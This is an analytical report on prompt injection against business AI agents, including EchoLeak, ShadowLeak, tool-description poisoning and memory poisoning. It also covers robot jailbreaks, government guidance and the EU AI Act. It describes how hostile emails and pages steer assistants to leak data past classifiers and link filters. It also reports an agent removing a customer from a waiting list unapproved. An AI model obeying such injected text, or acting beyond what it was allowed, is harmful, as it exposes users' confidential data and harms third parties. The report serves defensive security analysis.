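An AI office assistant can usually search everything its user can open, including mail and files. Microsoft 365 Copilot works this way, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. The assistant also reads mail from outside the company, so a stranger's text and the company's secrets can end up in the same prompt.

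In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security built a working attack on Copilot that exploited this, and reported it privately to Microsoft. The attacker only had to send an employee one email that looked like normal business correspondence. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved that email as background, instructions in the email made Copilot include confidential material in its answer. The employee's software then sent the material to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

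The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule that limited which sites the application could contact. Copilot's answer also did not mention the email, so the employee would at most have noticed what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft finished repairing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on June 11, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the score in the US National Vulnerability Database was 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

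The only known EchoLeak attack was the researchers' own demonstration, so Reddy and Gujral overstate it a little when they call it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from an AI product in real use. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier leak of this kind in Copilot, through a flaw reported in February 2024 and fixed that July. A hostile email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The user still had to click on that link, while EchoLeak required no click.

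Microsoft later reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside mail in some situations, which makes it less useful to people whose work depends on that mail. Amazon fixed a similar leak in its assistant Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links. Such changes block one way for data to leave the system, but the model can still obey a hostile email, so an attacker can look for another way to get data out.

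ShadowLeak, a flaw reported in June 2025, affected users who had connected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to a Gmail inbox. A hostile email could make the agent collect sensitive data and send it to an attacker's website. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and there is no public evidence of victims. The data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored its own computers might not have detected the theft.

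In August 2026, a researcher at the security company Adversa showed that a hostile web page could make the assistant Grok leak users' chats and personal information. Grok was still leaking data when the news came out, two months after its developer learned of the flaw, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026). In the same week, a separate attack got Copilot to reveal a password. A month earlier, researchers warned that a single phishing link could hijack ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder and create malicious agents inside a company, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*.

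All of these flaws were in products that companies used, which makes them stronger evidence than a laboratory test. They show that businesses were exposed, but not that anyone lost data to a criminal.

### Customer service

A customer service agent may look up accounts, change bookings or issue refunds. There is little public evidence on how often customers manage to manipulate such agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, relies on an invented example in which a company lets an agent sort support tickets and gives it broad access when the agent starts up. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool made by another firm, uses the agent to open customer accounts, and then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

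The example is plausible, and it shows why an agent's permissions matter more than its politeness. It can't show how often such attacks happen.

The better-known failures in customer service are mistakes that involve no attack. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had asked the chatbot on its website about fares for bereaved travellers and believed its wrong answer.

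In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a newer failure, in which an agent trying to help its user harmed another customer. The agent removed that customer from a waiting list, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*. The user hadn't approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it. For the business, the damage was much the same as a hostile agent would have caused. In response, the agency advised using agents only for low-risk tasks and having a person approve their actions.

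### Software development

Coding agents read other people's code, edit files and often run commands, so a successful injection can do more damage than one in a chatbot. In August 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in Amazon's coding tool Kiro, described in The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026). Hostile content in a project folder could make the agent send out sensitive data after a developer opened the folder and messaged the agent, which are both everyday tasks.

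Asking the user for permission doesn't always prevent an attack. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through an outside tool that appeared harmless when the user installed it. The tool later changed the description it gave the agent, and the agent then sent the user's WhatsApp history to the attacker. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) notes that the attack worked through another tool the user had already approved. A company can reduce this risk by checking tools again whenever their descriptions change.

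One successful attack can also affect later work. According to SmarterArticles, attackers now plant configuration files that agents load and trust in every new session. An agent's stored memory can cause the same problem. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The targets included an agent's stored memory and Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

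Software companies have an advantage over many other users of AI because they usually review and test code before releasing it, which can catch harmful changes made by a hijacked agent. But these checks don't protect the passwords and customer data on a developer's computer, which an agent can leak before anyone reviews its code. Even firms with good reviewers may therefore need to keep this data out of the agent's reach.

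### Finance and health care

In finance, the obvious danger is an unauthorised payment. The joint guidance on agents describes a company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The company's logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. Under the guidance, organisations should never give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, which would rule out this design.

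That case is invented, but real attackers do try to make agents pay them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a July 2026 report by the security company Zscaler of websites with hidden text meant to steer visiting agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The report doesn't show how much money the attackers have taken, if any.

A bank has less control over its customers' AI agents than over its own. pwn.watch's *Major U.S. banks detect unauthorized third-party AI agents inside customer accounts*, citing Axios, reports that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have all detected outside agents in customer accounts, and that most of these agents had logged in with the customer's own credentials. The agents may have been doing what the customers wanted, but if a hostile web page hijacked one, the bank would see only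 a payment from a customer with a valid login.

The public evidence in health care comes mainly from laboratory tests. In *Nature Communications* in 2025, Clusmann and colleagues reported that instructions hidden in medical images could make leading commercial models overlook visible lesions. They tested the models without a hospital's other checks, such as a radiologist who reads the same scan and might catch the error. A real attacker would also first have to get the instructions into a patient's images. The experiment is a good reason not to let such a model clear scans on its own, but it provides little evidence of how often hospitals face such attacks.

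### Robots, factories and utilities

Most industrial AI is not trained with human feedback. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), notes that predictive models still dominate industrial applications. These models do tasks such as classifying images or forecasting failures, and do not write text. They can also be misled, and the taxonomy cites altered images that caused self-driving cars to swerve into oncoming lanes. Such attacks exploit a general weakness of neural networks and do not depend on training with human feedback.

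Some robots depend on language models to turn a person's instructions into a plan of action. In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania jailbroke three such systems: a self-driving model, a wheeled research robot and a commercial robot dog. In many of their tests, every harmful task they tried succeeded. If a robot fails to refuse a harmful request, it can injure somebody rather than just produce bad text, as a chatbot would.

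Newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) tested what happens when an attacker places a small coloured patch in the camera's view. In the worst cases, simulated robots failed all their tasks. These laboratory results don't show how a factory robot would behave behind a safety fence with a separate emergency stop.

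The clearest official limit on language models in industry concerns operational technology, the computers and devices that run physical plants. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

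The guidance sorts uses of AI by the Purdue model, a standard description of how industrial networks are layered:

| Level | What operates there | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors and valves | Source of data for predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that spot abnormal readings |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or production line | Early warning of equipment faults |
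| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents, often with data exported from the plant |

Language models typically run in the top layer of a plant's systems, far from physical equipment such as valves. To maintain that separation, the agencies recommend sending data out of the plant network to the AI system without giving the system lasting access back in. They also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

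One-way data flow stops a hijacked model from opening a valve by itself, but the model can still give bad advice. If a supplier's document leads a maintenance assistant to report that a worn pump is sound, an engineer may leave the pump running. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration or temperature readings, which the document can't alter.

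Human oversight also protects a plant less than it may appear to, even when nobody attacks the system. According to the guidance, when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. False alarms can distract operators, and people who rely on AI for years may lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

The guidance is voluntary, so its publication doesn't establish how many plants follow it. BP and several security companies contributed, which suggests that the advice has some basis in industry practice.

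### How much risk should a company accept?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) assumes that some attacks will succeed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, argued that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. He called the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because developers may expect a similarly complete fix. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, also called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

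David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. The suggested rule is that a model processing someone's text should have no more permissions than that person has.

The rule is safe but awkward for the agent that buys valves. A supplier may submit a quote but may not see its rivals' prices or draft the order, so the agent shouldn't be able to do either while it reads that supplier's file. But the employee wants the agent to compare three quotes, so the company would have to split the job into separate steps, as CaMeL does.

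The NCSC article also recommends logging the model's actions, because attackers usually have to refine their attacks and failed tool calls can give early warning. Companies should be suspicious of any product that promises to stop prompt injection. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

NIST's taxonomy gives companies more cautious advice. It does not specify how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the use. It does say that designers may want to assume injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted material. It also cites the theorem of Wolf and colleagues as a sign that training alone may leave a model open to attack.

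Vassilev and colleagues still think adversarial testing is worthwhile, because it can make an attack take more effort than most attackers will put in. They suggest that high-stakes uses may need protections beyond testing. Mathematical proof that a system behaves correctly would be the strongest protection, and engineers already use it in aviation and cryptography. But it is expensive there, and nobody can yet apply it to models of today's size at an acceptable cost.

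The agencies' May 2026 guidance on agents goes further than either document. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider simpler solutions first, including dropping repetitive tasks that have little value. Many companies don't follow this. An assistant that searches an employee's whole mailbox handles sensitive data, as does a coding agent with access to a company's main product.

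### What the EU will require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of this advice a legal duty, but only for high-risk AI systems. These systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance.

The article requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, against the main attacks on training and use, including data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial examples. False preference labels would be a form of data poisoning. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but a hostile document plausibly counts as an adversarial example. For systems that keep learning after release, providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training.

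Annex III of the Act lists the stand-alone uses that can count as high-risk, including recruitment, credit assessment, and AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, can also qualify. An assistant that summarises mail, a coding agent or a chatbot that handles refunds would normally fall outside these categories. Article 15 would therefore not have applied to most of the products whose flaws researchers found in 2025 and 2026.

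A company that buys a general-purpose model and turns it into a tool for assessing credit can become the provider of a high-risk system and have to meet the requirements for such systems. It can't leave that duty entirely to the model's developer.

None of this is in force yet for high-risk systems. The rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on July 27, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products. Makers of industrial machines need to check how the rules apply to them, because the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists machinery as a special case.

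One reason for the delay was that companies needed technical standards before they could comply. Standards matter particularly for Article 15, because the Act doesn't say what attack success rate is low enough. Without them, a provider whose model resists 99.8% of injections may not know whether that is an appropriate level.

### Why are there so few documented losses?

Businesses use language models widely, but the public record contains few large losses from the attacks in this report. OWASP still ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk to language-model applications in August 2026, but Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports few incidents. This is the best argument against the more pessimistic forecasts, because two years of heavy use should have produced more victims if the weaknesses were as easy to exploit in business as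 in the laboratory.

Checks outside the model probably explain part of the difference. A bad draft does little harm if someone reviews it first, and the accounts department may catch a false invoice when comparing it with the delivery. A company with such checks can reasonably accept a model that attackers sometimes mislead. This reasoning weakens as companies remove the checks to save time or let agents act faster than people can review their work.

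Criminals may also have had easier ways to make money. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) reported that one person had used AI agents to automate more than 100 attacks, break into 27 organisations and steal over 600,000 card records. The victims and losses are much clearer here than in any of the injection cases above, but the attacker used the agents as tools and had no need to hijack a model that belonged to the victims.

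Interest in hijacking seems to be growing. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection by August 2026. SmarterArticles cites figures from the security company Check Point, whose detections of such injections rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all prompts it observed.

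These figures are only a rough warning. A detection may be a researcher's test or a false alarm, Check Point's customers may not be typical, and the company sells protection, so it has an interest in showing that threats are growing. The fivefold rise could also partly reflect better detection.

The best-confirmed prompt injection against agents in real use in 2026 came from a supplier, Alibaba Cloud. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the company had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for data on the user's computer and for the agents' operating instructions. In December, the company said that this was part of its measures against abuse and that it would stop. Its admission confirms the attempt, but doesn't establish that any agent complied or that anyone suffered a loss.

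The case is still awkward for companies that treat everyone as either a trusted partner or a hostile stranger. Most firms would trust a large cloud provider, so a filter that didn't check its messages would have missed these prompts, whatever the motive behind them.

The small number of known victims of these attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if all of them were easy to detect. EchoLeak would have looked like a broken image, ShadowLeak could have bypassed a company's monitoring, and a hijacked purchasing agent would leave records that look legitimate. A firm that discovers an attack may not disclose it, and a firm that finds a wrong payment may record it as fraud or a clerical error without examining the model's role. A vendor's statement that it has no evidence of misuse is therefore informative only if its logs would have shown the misuse.

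Product flaws are the best-documented part of the evidence because researchers earn recognition for finding them and vendors publish fixes. The record is therefore probably skewed towards assistants that researchers can buy and test. The public knows very little about the agents that banks, insurers and manufacturers have built for their own use.

### Limits that better security wouldn't remove

It is easy to attribute every restriction on AI to hostile attacks. The reasons given for the restrictions are more mixed:

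| Restriction | Main reason | Would it still be needed if nobody could hijack the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Options to keep outside mail away from Copilot | Prompt injection | Probably not |
| No links in Amazon Q for Business | Data leaks through links | Probably not |
| Agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Attacks and unintended actions | Partly |
| A person approves an agent's actions | Unintended actions, as in the waiting-list case | Yes |
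| No lasting AI access into a plant's network | The connection gives attackers a way in | Yes, because other attacks could use it |
| No safety decisions by language models in plants | Unreliable judgement and invented information | Yes |

The last restriction matters most for heavy industry. CISA and its partners justify it mainly by models' tendency to invent plausible falsehoods and by doubts about their reliability. Models can also respond too slowly for some control systems, which need an answer within a strict time limit. A language model that resisted every known injection could still misinterpret a pressure reading or answer too late.

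Office workers already tolerate AI assistants that make occasional mistakes because they can correct a bad summary, but they can't undo the theft of a confidential file. Better resistance to attack would therefore do more to expand the use of AI in offices than in plants, where engineers would first want evidence that the model is right often enough when nobody is attacking it.
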